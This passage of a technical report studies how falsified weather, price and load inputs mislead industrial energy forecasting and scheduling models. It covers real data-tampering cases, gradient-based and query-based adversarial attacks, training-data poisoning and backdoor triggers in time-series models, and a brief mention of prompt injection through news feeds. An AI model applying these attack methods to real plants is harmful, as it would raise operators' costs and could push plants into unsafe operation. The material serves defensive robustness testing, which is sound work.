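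The $50 million is the total of the penalties, including $26.5 million paid by Aquila. The regulator's announcement gives no figure for what the companies gained. It also doesn't establish that the indices moved, because Aquila and e prime were charged with attempted manipulation. The practice went beyond these six firms. The Oil & Gas Journal reported that El Paso and Dynegy had already paid $20 million and $5 million, respectively, to settle similar allegations. In 2007, a court ordered Concord Energy and two traders to pay $1.6 million, according to the CFTC's *Defendants Ordered to Pay $1.6 Million in Government's Attempted Manipulation Case* (2007).

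The regulator began its investigations in mid-2002 but does not say what prompted them. By then, Aquila had been sending false reports for more than three years. The other five companies kept sending them until September or October 2002, some months after the investigations began.

A false index is particularly hard for an industrial buyer to notice. The hydrogen plant can compare a wind forecast with the actual wind, but if a fertiliser plant buys gas at the index price, the false index is also the price on its bill. Its forecasting model may predict that price perfectly while the plant overpays. A better test is to ask the other party to a reported trade whether it took place, but the publisher can do this much more easily than the plant.

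### Comparing the cases

| | Paris thermometer (suspected) | Rain gauges | Gas price indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Bets that won about $34,000 | Insurance that paid about $3 million | Better results on trading positions, amount unknown |
| Access | A low barrier beside a public road | Weather stations spread over two states | The companies' normal role as suppliers of data |
| Size of change | Day's high raised by 3.1 °C on 15 April | Rain recorded as little or none | Invented and altered trades, effect on the indices unknown |
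| Time to discovery | Jump noticed at once, bets linked to it after nine days | First damage found after about six months | More than three years at Aquila |

People alter shared data when money depends on it, without needing to understand forecasting models. None of these methods required breaking into a computer. The values were false from the start, so digital signatures would not have exposed them.

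In both cases, payments went ahead after people had noticed strange readings. Hallali received his alert on 6 April, but the second winner still collected nine days later. Technicians were repairing rain gauges from January 2017, but the farmers still collected their insurance money by June. At first, the people who saw the readings had no reason to connect them with a payment. A plant can make that connection sooner if the person who checks its feeds knows which decisions depend on them and who could profit from a false value.

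Three groups of cases are too few to establish that plausible changes last longer than crude ones, although the table fits that pattern. The groups also differ in other ways. For example, a trading company that sends price reports attracts no attention, whereas a stranger with a cake pan at a weather station might.

### The cases nobody discovered

Known cases can't show how often people alter data, because they include only the tampering that was discovered. Suppose 100 people falsify a feed, ten of them crudely and 90 subtly. If nine of the crude changes and one of the subtle ones are discovered, 90% of known cases will be crude, even though most of the tampering was subtle. The Paris jumps and the vandalised gauges both left obvious traces.

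The rain-gauge fraud may have begun at least six years before the period covered by the criminal case. Mark Fox, a farmhand who helped to block gauges and later informed the government, said that the tampering dated from at least 2010. He also claimed that Esch had once dated it back to 2001. Prosecutors looked into earlier years but ran up against time limits for bringing charges. Fox was a poor witness, because he had extorted money from Esch and stood to receive a share of whatever the government recovered.

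Routine audits may not find such changes. If a reviewer compares a payment with the official rainfall, a claim based on a blocked gauge will look correct. The US crop insurance agency reported no fraud-related errors in a sample of policies for 2022, but that result is more reassuring about false paperwork than about blocked gauges.

None of the people in these cases set out to mislead an industrial AI tool. We found no public case of anyone doing so, but we did not search specifically for one, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened. Such an attack would leave fewer clues than the Paris bets, which anyone could look up. In Kortmann and Cramer's simulation, the hydrogen plant's power bill rose by only about 0.6%, which a manager would probably blame on ordinary forecast errors.

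## Measuring how far altered inputs move a forecast

An operator can run an attack on a copy of its own forecasting model to learn how easily someone could mislead it, because it has both the model and the data. The operator sets a limit on how much the inputs may change, called a perturbation budget, and finds the changes within that limit that move the forecast furthest. It then compares the resulting shift with the errors the model makes on ordinary days.

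The errors in a supplier's past forecasts help to set the budget, ε. If its temperature forecasts miss by more than 1 °C on one day in five, few people will find a 1 °C change odd, so 1 °C is a fair value. A larger budget allows more harm but makes the change easier to notice. *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting* (Liang, Liang and colleagues) treats damage and stealth as two goals that an attacker has to balance. The test is therefore worth repeating with several budgets.

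### A model with three inputs

Suppose a utility predicts tomorrow afternoon's load from temperature forecasts for three towns. Its linear model multiplies each temperature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. In this invented example, the weights are 15, −6 and 4 MW per °C. The three towns usually warm up together, so the fitting procedure can't separate their effects well. It may give one town too much weight and correct the excess with a negative weight on another. The −6 therefore doesn't mean that hot weather reduces demand in the second town.

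If all three forecasts rise by 1 °C, the load forecast rises by

15 − 6 + 4 = 13 MW

If the three forecasts instead have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the load forecast has a standard deviation of

√(15² + 6² + 4²) = √277 ≈ 16.6 MW

An attacker who can change each temperature by up to 1 °C chooses the sign of each change. He raises the first and third temperatures and lowers the second, which moves the forecast by

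15 + 6 + 4 = 25 MW

A 25 MW shift is 1.5 times the spread from independent errors. If those errors follow a normal distribution, they push the forecast up by at least that much on about one day in 15. The utility would therefore have no reason to find such a shift unusual, but an attacker can choose the day on which it happens.

The result depends on how the budget limits the attacker. If he can alter only one of the three input forecasts, he picks the first town's and moves the resulting forecast by 15 MW. A reviewer who knows that the inputs come from separate suppliers might consider this figure more realistic.

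The attacker's advantage over chance grows with the number of inputs. With *n* inputs of equal weight *w*, the worst choice of signs moves the forecast by *nw* for each unit of ε, while independent errors of one unit give a spread of √*n* · *w*. The ratio is √*n*, which is 1.7 for three inputs and 100 for 10,000. Real weather errors are not independent, because a late front affects a whole region. If all the weights have the same sign and all the errors move together, ordinary errors do as much harm as an attacker could. The attacker gains most where a model has many inputs with opposing weights, because ordinary errors then largely cancel, while the attacker can choose signs that make the errors add up.

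### Gradients and the sign method

A neural network's response to one input depends on the values of the others, so no fixed list of weights describes it. The *gradient*, written ∇f(x), replaces the weights. It lists how much the forecast *f* changes per unit change in each input, measured at the current inputs *x*. In the three-town model, the gradient is (15, −6, 4) whatever the weather. In a network, it could be (15, −6, 4) on a hot day and (−9, 2, −3) on a cold one. The software that trains neural networks already calculates gradients, so the operator can get them with little extra work.

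The *single-step sign method* moves every input by the full ε in the direction that raises the forecast:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇f(x))

The sign is +1 for a positive entry and −1 for a negative one. To lower the forecast, the tester subtracts the second term instead of adding it. In the three-town model, this gives exactly 25 MW.

In a network, the gradient is accurate only near the current inputs, so a long step can overshoot. Suppose that load is lowest at 18 °C, the forecast temperature is 17 °C and ε is 3 °C. A single step meant to lower the load forecast raises the temperature to 20 °C, where air conditioning has started to increase the load again. The *iterated sign method* takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

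xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇f(xₖ)))

The clip function pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its true value. Most papers call this method projected gradient descent. If the tester reverses the sign to lower the load, the method stops close to 18 °C. To simulate a targeted attack, the tester replaces *f* with a measure of the distance between the model's forecast and the attacker's chosen forecast, then takes steps that reduce that distance.

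Neither method is certain to find the worst case. *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023), by Ruan and colleagues, treats the choice of false weather data as an optimisation problem that contains the whole forecasting network. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so their iterative method looks for a near-optimal solution. The shift found by such a test is therefore a lower bound on how far the forecast can move, and a small shift may only mean that the search was poor.

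An operator that buys its forecasts from a vendor and can't see the model's gradient can estimate it by raising and lowering one input at a time slightly and comparing the two forecasts.

### Load forecasts

The usual starting point for load forecasts is the study by Chen and colleagues, in which the attacker alters only temperatures. They collected hourly Swiss load from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. They trained three neural networks on 80% of the data and kept the rest for validation and testing. The first, a feed-forward network, receives all the past hours at once. The second, a recurrent network, processes them in order. The third, an LSTM (long short-term memory), is a recurrent network built to retain information from earlier hours.

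As a benchmark, they ran a white-box attack with the iterated sign method. They then tried two attacks that don't require the model's parameters. In the first, called "learn and attack", the attacker trains a substitute network on historical data, uses it to compute false temperatures and sends them to the real model. In the second, the attacker estimates the gradient by querying the real model. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the load when the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C).

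| Network | True temperatures | Attack through a substitute | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The errors grew six to eight times. On the recurrent network, the query attack did about as much harm as the white-box attack, so keeping the parameters secret protects a model very little if outsiders can query it. Chen and colleagues trained the substitute model on the same data as the real one, and they acknowledge that less or different data could weaken the attack that relies on it.

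Even when input temperatures were altered by no more than 1 °F (0.6 °C), the recurrent network's forecast moved by more than 500 MW in some hours. Swiss load in the study is normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, so this is at least 5% of the load. National demand is unlikely to change that much in response to so small a temperature change. The network had probably learned to respond more strongly to some combinations of temperatures than customers do. An operator can look for the same fault without attack software by checking whether the forecast moves further than past demand ever did for a similar change in the weather.

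Chen and colleagues don't compare their attacks with random temperature errors of the same size, so their figures don't separate the effect of choosing the worst direction from the effect of any 2 °C error. An operator who repeats the test should also run it with random errors of that size.

On a laptop, both methods took less than 0.6 seconds on average to produce a set of false temperatures, so the calculation is no obstacle to an attacker. The attacker may not need to alter every forecast either. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) extends the work to grids with a separate load forecast for each node, and its algorithm selects a subset of those forecasts to falsify.

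### Wind and solar forecasts

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) attacked two wind power models under the same limit on how much the inputs could change, and the models reacted very differently. One was an LSTM that forecasts a single wind farm's output for the next eight hours from its past 12 hours of output and a wind speed forecast for the site. They trained a separate copy for each of ten Australian farms. The other was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, that forecasts onshore wind power for the whole of Germany from weather maps. It uses five hourly maps for each hour it forecasts, and each map divides the country and its surroundings into 8,500 squares, 10 km on each side.

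The attacker could change any wind speed by about 0.5 m/s but could not alter the record of past output. As a baseline, Heinrich and colleagues drew random changes of the same size 100 times and kept the most harmful draw. The errors below are percentages of installed capacity.

| Model | True wind speeds | Random changes | Iterated sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farm | 12.9% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
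| Germany | 5.2% | 5.2% | 46.2% |

Random changes hardly affected either model. An operator who had tested only with random noise would have concluded that the German model was safe.

The German model was also more accurate on true data, although forecasts for a whole country are generally easier because local errors cancel out. The researchers could make its forecasts follow almost any shape, including a zigzag that no weather would produce. In one example, forcing a chosen shape on the wind farm model's forecast required changing wind speeds by up to about 10 m/s, and the altered wind speeds then had a similar shape to the false power forecast. The wind farm model's response was therefore reasonable, since it predicted high output only when its inputs showed strong wind.

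Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The √*n* rule supports this, giving a ratio of about 3 for the eight wind speeds altered in the wind farm attack and about 200 for the 42,500 values in five maps. The two models also differ in design, location and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of inputs. But it suggests that an operator who replaces a few wind speeds with a detailed map should repeat the robustness test on the new model, even if it is more accurate.

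The researchers chose 0.5 m/s partly because a change in wind speed of that size should never alter the output of a common type of turbine by more than 10% of its capacity. The German forecast's error rose from 5.2% to 46.2%, so the forecast must have moved by about 41% of capacity on average, four times that limit. An operator can use the limit as a pass mark when testing a forecast, regardless of how the attack was found.

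Ruan and colleagues attacked renewable energy forecasts by altering weather data from an external API, the same method Chen and colleagues used. They measured the disruption this caused on a simulated 30-node grid, so their result is hard to compare with Heinrich and colleagues' forecast errors. For solar power, Heinrich and colleagues cite 2021 work by Tang, Mao and Nelms on attacks that make the forecast wrong in any direction. More recent tests on solar data use a newer kind of model.

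### Foundation models and language models

A *time-series foundation model* is trained on a large collection of data series from many fields and can forecast a series it has never seen without further training. This appeals to operators with little data of their own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six such models on eight datasets. Each model forecasts a series from that series' past values, so the attacker alters this history, such as past prices, rather than a separate input such as a weather forecast.

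They used the iterated sign method on the four models whose gradients they could calculate. They also attacked all six models with a random search, which tries one change after another and keeps those that help the attack, without using the model's internals. The table shows the error under attack as a multiple of the normal error, averaged over several budgets.

| Model | Electricity, gradient | Electricity, search | Solar, gradient | Solar, search |
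|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 28.3 | 2.5 | 49.8 | 4.0 |
| TimeMoE | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| UniTS | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Moirai | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Chronos | – | 1.1 | – | 1.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.5 | – | 2.6 |

TimesFM is far more sensitive than the other models to an attacker who knows its internals, which anyone can get because its developers have published them. TimeMoE resisted the gradient method better than the cruder search. Zhang and colleagues think this is because switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradient. If so, TimeMoE still has weaknesses that the gradient method misses, and an operator who ran only that test would overestimate its robustness.

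The solar errors grew more than the electricity errors in every comparison. Part of this difference may come from changes that a simple check would reject, because the researchers limited the size and number of changes but did not rule out impossible values, such as solar output at midnight. They also allowed larger changes than Heinrich and colleagues did, between 0.25 and 1 standard deviation on standardised data compared with 0.15.

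The most recent values in the history were usually the most sensitive. This helps an attacker who gains access late, since he doesn't have to rewrite months of records. A longer history made normal forecasts more accurate but gave the attacker more values to alter. When the researchers extended it from 128 to 512 values and let the attacker alter half of them, the error under the gradient attack grew more than sevenfold. Scaling or shifting a whole forecast was also easier than changing a few hours of it. For the hydrogen plant, a general shift in price would matter little, because the plant responds to price differences between hours.

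Some operators use general language models, which read a series as text and predict the next numbers as they would words. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared these with TimeGPT, a commercial foundation model, and two smaller networks, iTransformer and TimesNet. The models received 96 past values and forecast the next 48. The attacker had no access to the models beyond querying them, and could change each input value by 2% of the dataset's average. The table shows how much the attack raised the average error, with the effect of random noise of the same strength in brackets.

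| Model | Electrical transformer data | Road traffic | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15% (5%) | 56% (11%) | 31% (20%) |
| TimeGPT | 3% (1%) | 1% (0%) | 51% (12%) |
| iTransformer | 4% (−1%) | 4% (2%) | 18% (10%) |
| TimesNet | 5% (0%) | 2% (1%) | 5% (6%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the large models are generally less robust than the small ones. This was true of GPT-4, but TimeGPT was at least as steady as the small networks on the transformer and traffic data. The small networks had also been trained on each dataset, while GPT-4 and TimeGPT had not, which may explain some of the gap.

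The attack was weak. As Liu and colleagues describe it, it sends the model one randomly altered copy of the series and uses the resulting forecast to decide how to change all 96 values. That forecast shows only whether a random pattern of rises and falls moves the output the right way, not how the output responds to each value separately. An attacker who sent more queries could probably do better. The language models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from the percentages.

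The six foundation models differ from each other in sensitivity more than GPT-4 differs from a small network, so these two studies don't show that newer forecasting models are always more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues found that larger versions of a model were mostly more sensitive to the gradient attack, but size made no consistent difference when the attacker had to search without the gradient. None of these studies tested Chen and colleagues' networks and a foundation model on the same data with the same budget. An operator would need that comparison before replacing one with the other, and can run it on its own data.

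Liu and colleagues altered only numerical inputs. A language model that also reads news could raise its price forecast because of a fake report of a power station failure. Limits on the size of an alteration, such as 1 °C or 2%, have no obvious equivalent for text, since changing a single word can reverse a report's meaning. Text can also contain instructions that the model then follows, an attack called prompt injection. *Mind the Intention* (2026), a study of attacks on forecasts for local power grids, does not cover language models or models with mixed inputs. An operator who adds a news feed therefore can't rely on tests of numerical inputs to show that the forecast is safe.

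### Poisoned training data

Poisoned data has no effect until the operator retrains the model, and even then a test of the new model's sensitivity to altered inputs may reveal nothing unusual. Researchers often simulate poisoning by raising or lowering randomly chosen past load values. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes a version in which the attacker raises k% of the values by p%. Raising 30% of them by 20% increases the average by 6%. Ordinary regression learns the average load for given conditions, so its forecasts are also about 6% too high. For a load of 8,000 MW, the error is 480 MW every day, roughly what Chen and colleagues caused in their worst hours with a 1 °F change. But the attacker has to alter more than 5,000 values in two years of hourly data.

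Altering the history of a feed instead changes the weights a model learns from it. Suppose a price model has a single input, the wind forecast, and someone adds random errors to the archived forecasts. The average stays the same, but the link between wind and price looks weaker. The weight that regression gives to wind falls by a fifth if the errors have half the standard deviation of the wind forecasts, and by half if they have the same standard deviation. The model then predicts too high a price on windy days and too low a price on calm ones.

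Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, compared four types of model trained on falsified load histories: linear regression, a neural network, support vector regression and fuzzy regression. The accuracy of all four fell sharply as the falsification increased. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, concludes from their work that widely used models can't produce reliable load forecasts after a large attack of this kind. Switching to another common type of model therefore gives little protection. The comparison is less informative about small changes. It also applies more directly to a company that downloads its load or price history from a public platform than to a utility, which often keeps its own load records.

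A *backdoor* needs far fewer false values. The attacker inserts a chosen pattern, the trigger, at a few places in the training data and follows each one with the outcome he wants the model to predict. For example, he adds a small dip and rise to three hours of archived wind forecasts and lowers the prices that follow. The retrained model forecasts normally until the same dip and rise appear in a live wind forecast, and then it predicts a low price. Comparing forecasts with real prices on ordinary days won't reveal the backdoor.

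*TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, names *BACKTIME* (2024) as the first study to plant a backdoor in a forecasting model. *BACKTIME* found that a backdoor works best when the attacker places it at times when a clean model already makes large errors. These are also the times when an operator is least likely to find a strange forecast suspicious. The first attacks controlled at most 12 future values, and *BadTime* (2025) extended this to 720, a month of hourly values. *Mind the Intention* designs the backdoor around the decisions that follow from the forecast.

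The attack in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) requires no knowledge of the model's design or how the operator trains it, but the attacker needs full access to the training data and must later get the trigger into a live input. *TimeGuard* criticises *BadTime* for assuming control over every input variable, since the variables usually come from different sources. That objection is fair for an attacker at one supplier, but weaker for someone inside the hydrogen plant's database, where all five inputs end up and one password might give access to both the archive and the live values.

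An operator can measure how much poisoned data would change its forecasts by falsifying part of a copy of its archive, retraining the model on that copy, and comparing the old and new models on unaltered data. The test has to follow the plant's real retraining schedule, because the schedule affects how long false data stays in the training set. If the plant retrains every month on the latest two years of data, one false day is included in about 24 rounds of training.

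### What laboratory tests leave out

In a laboratory, an attack is calculated from the exact data the model will use. In a live system, the supplier may update the morning's weather forecast before the model runs. An attacker who worked from the earlier version then has to recalculate his changes and still have access when the update arrives. An operator can test for this by calculating the changes on an early version of the forecast, adding them to the final version and measuring how much of the shift in the model's output remains.

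Most tests also treat each forecast as a separate event. A model that runs every hour on the past 128 values uses each hour's value 128 times, first as the newest input and later as an older one. The false value that would distort the forecast most changes from run to run. The attacker can keep changing the past value, which leaves the operator different versions of the same hour to compare, or keep one false value and accept a weaker effect. Zhang and colleagues found that recent values matter most, which suggests that the effect would fade within hours unless the attacker also falsifies new data as it arrives.

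Staff and other software may also intervene. A forecaster who sees 46% of Germany's wind capacity disappear from the forecast would probably check the weather map before acting on it. Many operators combine several models, and false data that misleads one may have little effect on another. Published tests usually measure the raw output of a single model, so they may overstate the effect on the schedule.

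Averages can understate what an attacker can do, because they include days when an attack achieves little, whereas a real attacker can wait for a day when the model is especially sensitive. Suppose a given budget moves a forecast by 100 MW on 29 days of a month and by 900 MW on the remaining one. The average shift is about 127 MW, but an attacker who waits for the sensitive day can move the forecast by 900 MW. An operator should therefore record both the average and the largest shift in its test, along with the conditions in which the largest occurred.

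## Working out what a false forecast costs the operator

A small forecast error can change the plan completely, even when a much larger one would leave it unchanged. To find out what a falsified feed would cost, an operator therefore has to run the altered forecast through its optimiser and calculate the cost of the resulting plan at real prices.

A hypothetical plant needs 4 MWh of electricity over four hours and can use between 0.5 and 1.5 MWh in each. The real hourly prices are €40, €60, €80 and €100 per MWh. If the plant runs steadily, it pays €280. The best schedule uses 1.5 MWh in each of the first two hours and 0.5 MWh in each of the last two, and costs €240. The table shows what the plant pays if it plans with other forecasts.

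| Forecast prices (€/MWh) | Mean error (€/MWh) | Hours in which the plant runs hard | Real bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0 | 1 and 2 | €240 |
| 70, 90, 110, 130 | 30 | 1 and 2 | €240 |
| 40, 71, 69, 100 | 5.5 | 1 and 3 | €260 |
| 71, 71, 69, 69 | 21 | 3 and 4 | €320 |

Raising every forecast price by €30 costs the plant nothing, because the first two hours still look cheapest. Forecasting 71 and 69 for the middle hours swaps their order and costs the plant €20, although the mean error is less than a fifth as large. The last forecast is also more accurate than the second, but it makes the plant pay €40 more than if it had ignored prices and run steadily.

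A better measure of harm than forecast error is the *decision cost*, the amount by which the false forecast raises the real bill:

decision cost = c · x(f′) − c · x(f)

Here *c* is the list of real prices, *f* the unaltered forecast, *f′* the altered one, and *x* the plan that the optimiser makes from each. The dot means that each hour's price is multiplied by that hour's consumption and the results are added up. Researchers often use a related measure called regret, which compares the plan with the one the optimiser would have made from the real prices. Regret includes the cost of ordinary forecast errors. If the unaltered forecast had already swapped the two middle hours, the plant would have paid €260 anyway, and an attacker who caused the same swap would have added no cost.

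### Why the cost rises in jumps

The plant's scheduling problem is a *linear program*, so the bill and all the limits are simple sums of the hourly quantities. The plans that satisfy every limit make up the *feasible set*. Once the plant has chosen its consumption for three hours, the fourth follows from the total, so the set can be drawn as a three-dimensional solid. The solid is an octahedron with steady running at its centre. At each of its six corners, the plant runs hard in two of the four hours.

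A linear bill is always lowest at a corner, although several corners can tie. The optimiser therefore chooses one of six plans, which cost €240, €260, €280, €280, €300 and €320 at real prices. A false price changes which corner looks cheapest but doesn't move the corners. Small changes usually leave the same corner looking cheapest and cost the operator nothing, until one more euro makes the optimiser switch to another corner. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, describe the same pattern for linear programs in general. Regret is zero as long as the forecast and the real prices lead to the same corner, however large the forecast error.

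An operator can calculate how close a plan is to such a jump. In the example, the third hour costs €20 more than the second. An attacker who can move each price by up to €10 can make the two hours look equally expensive but can't reverse their order. If the middle prices were €69 and €70, a change of just over 50 cents in each would reverse the order, but the swap would cost the plant only €1.

This also puts a ceiling on the loss. The optimiser moves consumption from one hour to another only if the second looks at least as cheap. The real price difference between them therefore can't be greater than the forecast errors in the two hours added together. In the example, the errors add up to €22 and the swap costs €20. If no hourly price forecast is wrong by more than *δ* and the plant shifts *M* MWh relative to the best plan, its regret is at most

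2 · δ · M

If a plant can shift 25 MWh a day and its price forecasts are never wrong by more than €15/MWh, false forecasts can cost it at most €750 a day, however an attacker chooses the errors. This limit is often far above the actual loss, but the operator can calculate it without simulating an attack on the optimiser.

Raising all the forecast prices is harmless here only because the plant must use 4 MWh whatever the price. Suppose it could stop instead, and its product was worth €75 for each MWh of electricity used. It should then run in the hours when electricity costs €40 and €60 per MWh. If every forecast is €30 too high, electricity in the second hour appears to cost €90, so the plant stays idle for that hour and loses €15 of profit on each MWh it would have used.

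### The electrolysis simulations

Kortmann and Cramer tested the difference between forecast error and decision cost on the German day-ahead market. Their price model is a convolutional network with about 374,000 parameters. Its mean squared error was 0.11 on both the training data and the test month, November 2024, so it predicted new days about as well as the days it was trained on.

They represented production with a general model that can be adapted to many processes by changing a few figures, such as the power range, the size of the product store and how fast power can change. They began with an invented process that normally draws 1 MW and can go down to 0.5 MW. Its store holds three hours of production and must be half full at the start and end of each day. They varied the spare capacity by setting the maximum power between 5% and 50% above normal. Without an attack, following the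 price forecasts saved 3.2% of the electricity bill with the least spare capacity and 8.3% with the most, compared with steady running. These savings allow for the forecasting model's ordinary errors.

They then altered the load, wind, solar and past price data with the iterated sign method, using ten steps and two different aims. The *untargeted attack* pushes the price forecast as far as possible from the unaltered one. The *mirror attack* tries to turn the day's price curve upside down and exaggerate it. Its target for each hour is

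μ − 3 · (y − μ)

where *y* is the unaltered forecast for that hour and *μ* the day's average. For the four-hour plant, whose average price is €70, the target would be €160, €100, €40 and −€20. With a small budget, the attack only moves the forecast part of the way towards its target.

The untargeted attack shifted the forecast two to three times as much as the mirror attack but cost the plant less. At budgets up to 0.1, the largest that Kortmann and Cramer call stealthy, the untargeted attack hardly changed the plant's costs, while the mirror attack raised them moderately and left about 90% of the financial advantage the process had gained by following prices. At a budget of 0.5, the mirror attack eliminated that advantage, while the untargeted attack left more than 70% of it.

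Kortmann and Cramer explain this by the corners of the feasible set. The untargeted attack tends to raise or lower the whole day's prices together, whereas the mirror attack changes which hours look cheap. They correctly argue that multiplying all prices by the same factor leaves the best plan unchanged. Adding the same amount to every price also leaves it unchanged, but only because their invented process uses a fixed amount of electricity each day. A process that becomes less efficient at some power levels uses a different total in each plan, so adding the same amount to every price can change its schedule.

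They supported the explanation by comparing the optimal basis, a list of variables that identifies the corner, before and after each attack. The mirror attack changed more of the basis than the untargeted one. With a budget of 0.5, about 45% of the basis changed for the process with 50% spare capacity, compared with about 5% for the process with 5% spare capacity. Processes with more spare capacity lost more money but kept a similar share of their savings, at least at moderate budgets.

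The four electrolysis processes gave similar results. The table shows how much each saved in November 2024 by following prices, and how much the mirror attack reduced those savings.

| Process | Normal power | Savings without attack | Loss at ε = 0.1 | Loss at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 15 MW | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine | 2.3 MW | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
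| Aluminium | 90 MW | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen | 100 MW | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

At the larger budget, the aluminium plant would have done better to run steadily. The hydrogen plant, unlike the others, can shut down completely, which adds yes-or-no decisions to its scheduling problem. Its feasible set is therefore not a single solid with flat faces, but Kortmann and Cramer found no sign that this made the plant more or less vulnerable.

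The hydrogen plant's loss at the smaller budget is 0.6% of its bill, or 5% of its savings. The second figure is more useful to a manager deciding whether following prices is worth the risk, because the plant has to buy most of the electricity anyway.

### How far the 90% figure can be trusted

Kortmann and Cramer chose the stealth limit by eye, and the result depends heavily on it because losses grow faster than the budget. When they doubled the budget from 0.05 to 0.1, the hydrogen plant's loss rose about fourfold, from €10,100 to €40,900. A larger budget lets the attacker swap more pairs of hours, and the extra pairs have larger price differences, so each swap costs the plant more. Interpolating between the losses at 0.1 and 0.5 gives a loss of roughly €150,000 at a budget of 0.2, or a sixth of the savings.

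A limit of 0.2 may well be realistic. Someone who sees the altered and true curves on one plot can spot small differences, but an operator receives only the altered curve. Software, though, might notice changes that a person would miss, so an operator should repeat the calculation with the largest change that gets past its own checks rather than adopt 0.1.

The 90% figure also comes from a single month. Kortmann and Cramer repeated the test for every month of 2024, retraining the price model each time, but they report the effect of the attack only for a budget of 0.5 and for the invented process with the most spare capacity. That process still saved money under attack in summer, but its savings fell to around zero in winter. They attribute the difference to solar power, which gives summer prices a strong daily pattern that the attack had trouble inverting. November is therefore unlikely to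 have been an unusually easy month for the plant, which makes the result somewhat more reassuring.

A monthly total can still obscure days with large losses. At the hydrogen plant, the attack changed several on-off decisions on some days and none on others, so an attacker who chose which days to attack might cause most of the loss with far fewer false forecasts.

Another weakness of the mirror attack is that it targets a price curve rather than the plant's bill. It is designed to reduce the squared distance to that curve, so it gives most weight to the hours furthest from their targets. For the four-hour plant, the first and last hours are €120 from their targets and the middle ones only €40. Suppose an attacker can change the prices by €22 in total. To move towards the target curve, the attacker might raise the first price to €51 and lower the last to €89, which leaves the schedule unchanged.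 An attacker trying to raise the bill would instead use the €22 to change the middle prices, which would cost the plant €20.

A real attacker alters the wind or load forecast instead of the prices, but faces the same conflict because one change to the wind forecast can affect several hourly prices. Kortmann and Cramer acknowledge that a better-designed attack might do more damage, and they recommend building the optimiser's sensitivity into future tests. However, their attacker has full knowledge of the price model, and a less informed one might do less damage. The 90% is therefore a measured result for one fairly simple attack by a very well-informed attacker, not a guaranteed minimum.

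### Why a battery has more to lose

Earlier work on battery trading was less reassuring. Cramer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage*, simulated a 1,200 kWh battery that buys electricity on the day-ahead market when predicted prices are low and sells when they are high. The attacker doesn't know the price model or the scheduling model, so he collects the system's public input forecasts and its trades, and trains a substitute model to predict the trades directly from the forecasts.

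This attack targets the decision and needs no price forecast. The attacker uses the substitute model's gradient to push each hour's trade towards the historical average, because a battery that trades the same amount at all times can't profit from price differences. On 1 July 2019, the unaltered schedule charged the battery between midnight and 4 a.m. and discharged it between 5 and 7 a.m., when prices peaked. One of the attacks made the battery charge between 6 and 7 a.m. instead.

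Cramer compared three price models over every day of 2019. With either of two neural networks, profits fell quickly as the attacker's budget grew and turned into losses. With LASSO regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small, profits fell much more slowly because its forecasts stay close to a constant that the attacker can't influence. But LASSO also earned considerably less than the networks when nobody was attacking, so an operator would give up profit on ordinary days to get this robustness.

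Cramer had previously compared a battery with a chlorine plant in *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*. The attack, designed to change the price forecast as much as possible, caused considerable losses mainly for the battery. One likely reason is that a battery earns money only from price differences. With the four-hour prices, a half-full battery could buy 1 MWh at €40 and sell it at €100, making €60. If a false forecast reversed the two trades, it would sell at €40, buy back at €100 and lose €60. In the worst case, the plant in the same example pays €320 instead of €240, a third more, but it still has its product to sell.

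The battery and electrolysis studies are hard to compare directly because they cover different years and the battery study doesn't report which budgets would go undetected. The battery attacker also needs a record of the company's trades, which is harder to get than public forecasts. Even so, battery traders shouldn't expect to keep 90% of their profit just because an electrolysis plant kept 90% of its savings.

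### When the forecast sets a limit

A false price mainly costs the operator money, but a false forecast used to calculate one of the optimiser's limits can also make the plan unsafe. For example, suppose a factory's grid connection can carry 1.5 MW and its solar roof is forecast to produce 0.5 MW, so the optimiser schedules 2 MW of machinery. If the roof produces only 0.1 MW, the factory draws 1.9 MW from the grid, and its protection equipment may cut the power in the middle of a production run.

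The electricity bill doesn't measure that harm. An operator can put a price on an interruption and add it to the decision cost, but the total then depends mostly on the chosen price. Recording the two kinds of harm separately is clearer, with lost money in euros and unsafe operation as the size and duration of each limit breach.

The two are partly linked. The cheapest plans lie at operating limits, often with the plant running at full power or its tank nearly empty. A false price can therefore leave a plant with little stored product to draw on in a breakdown.

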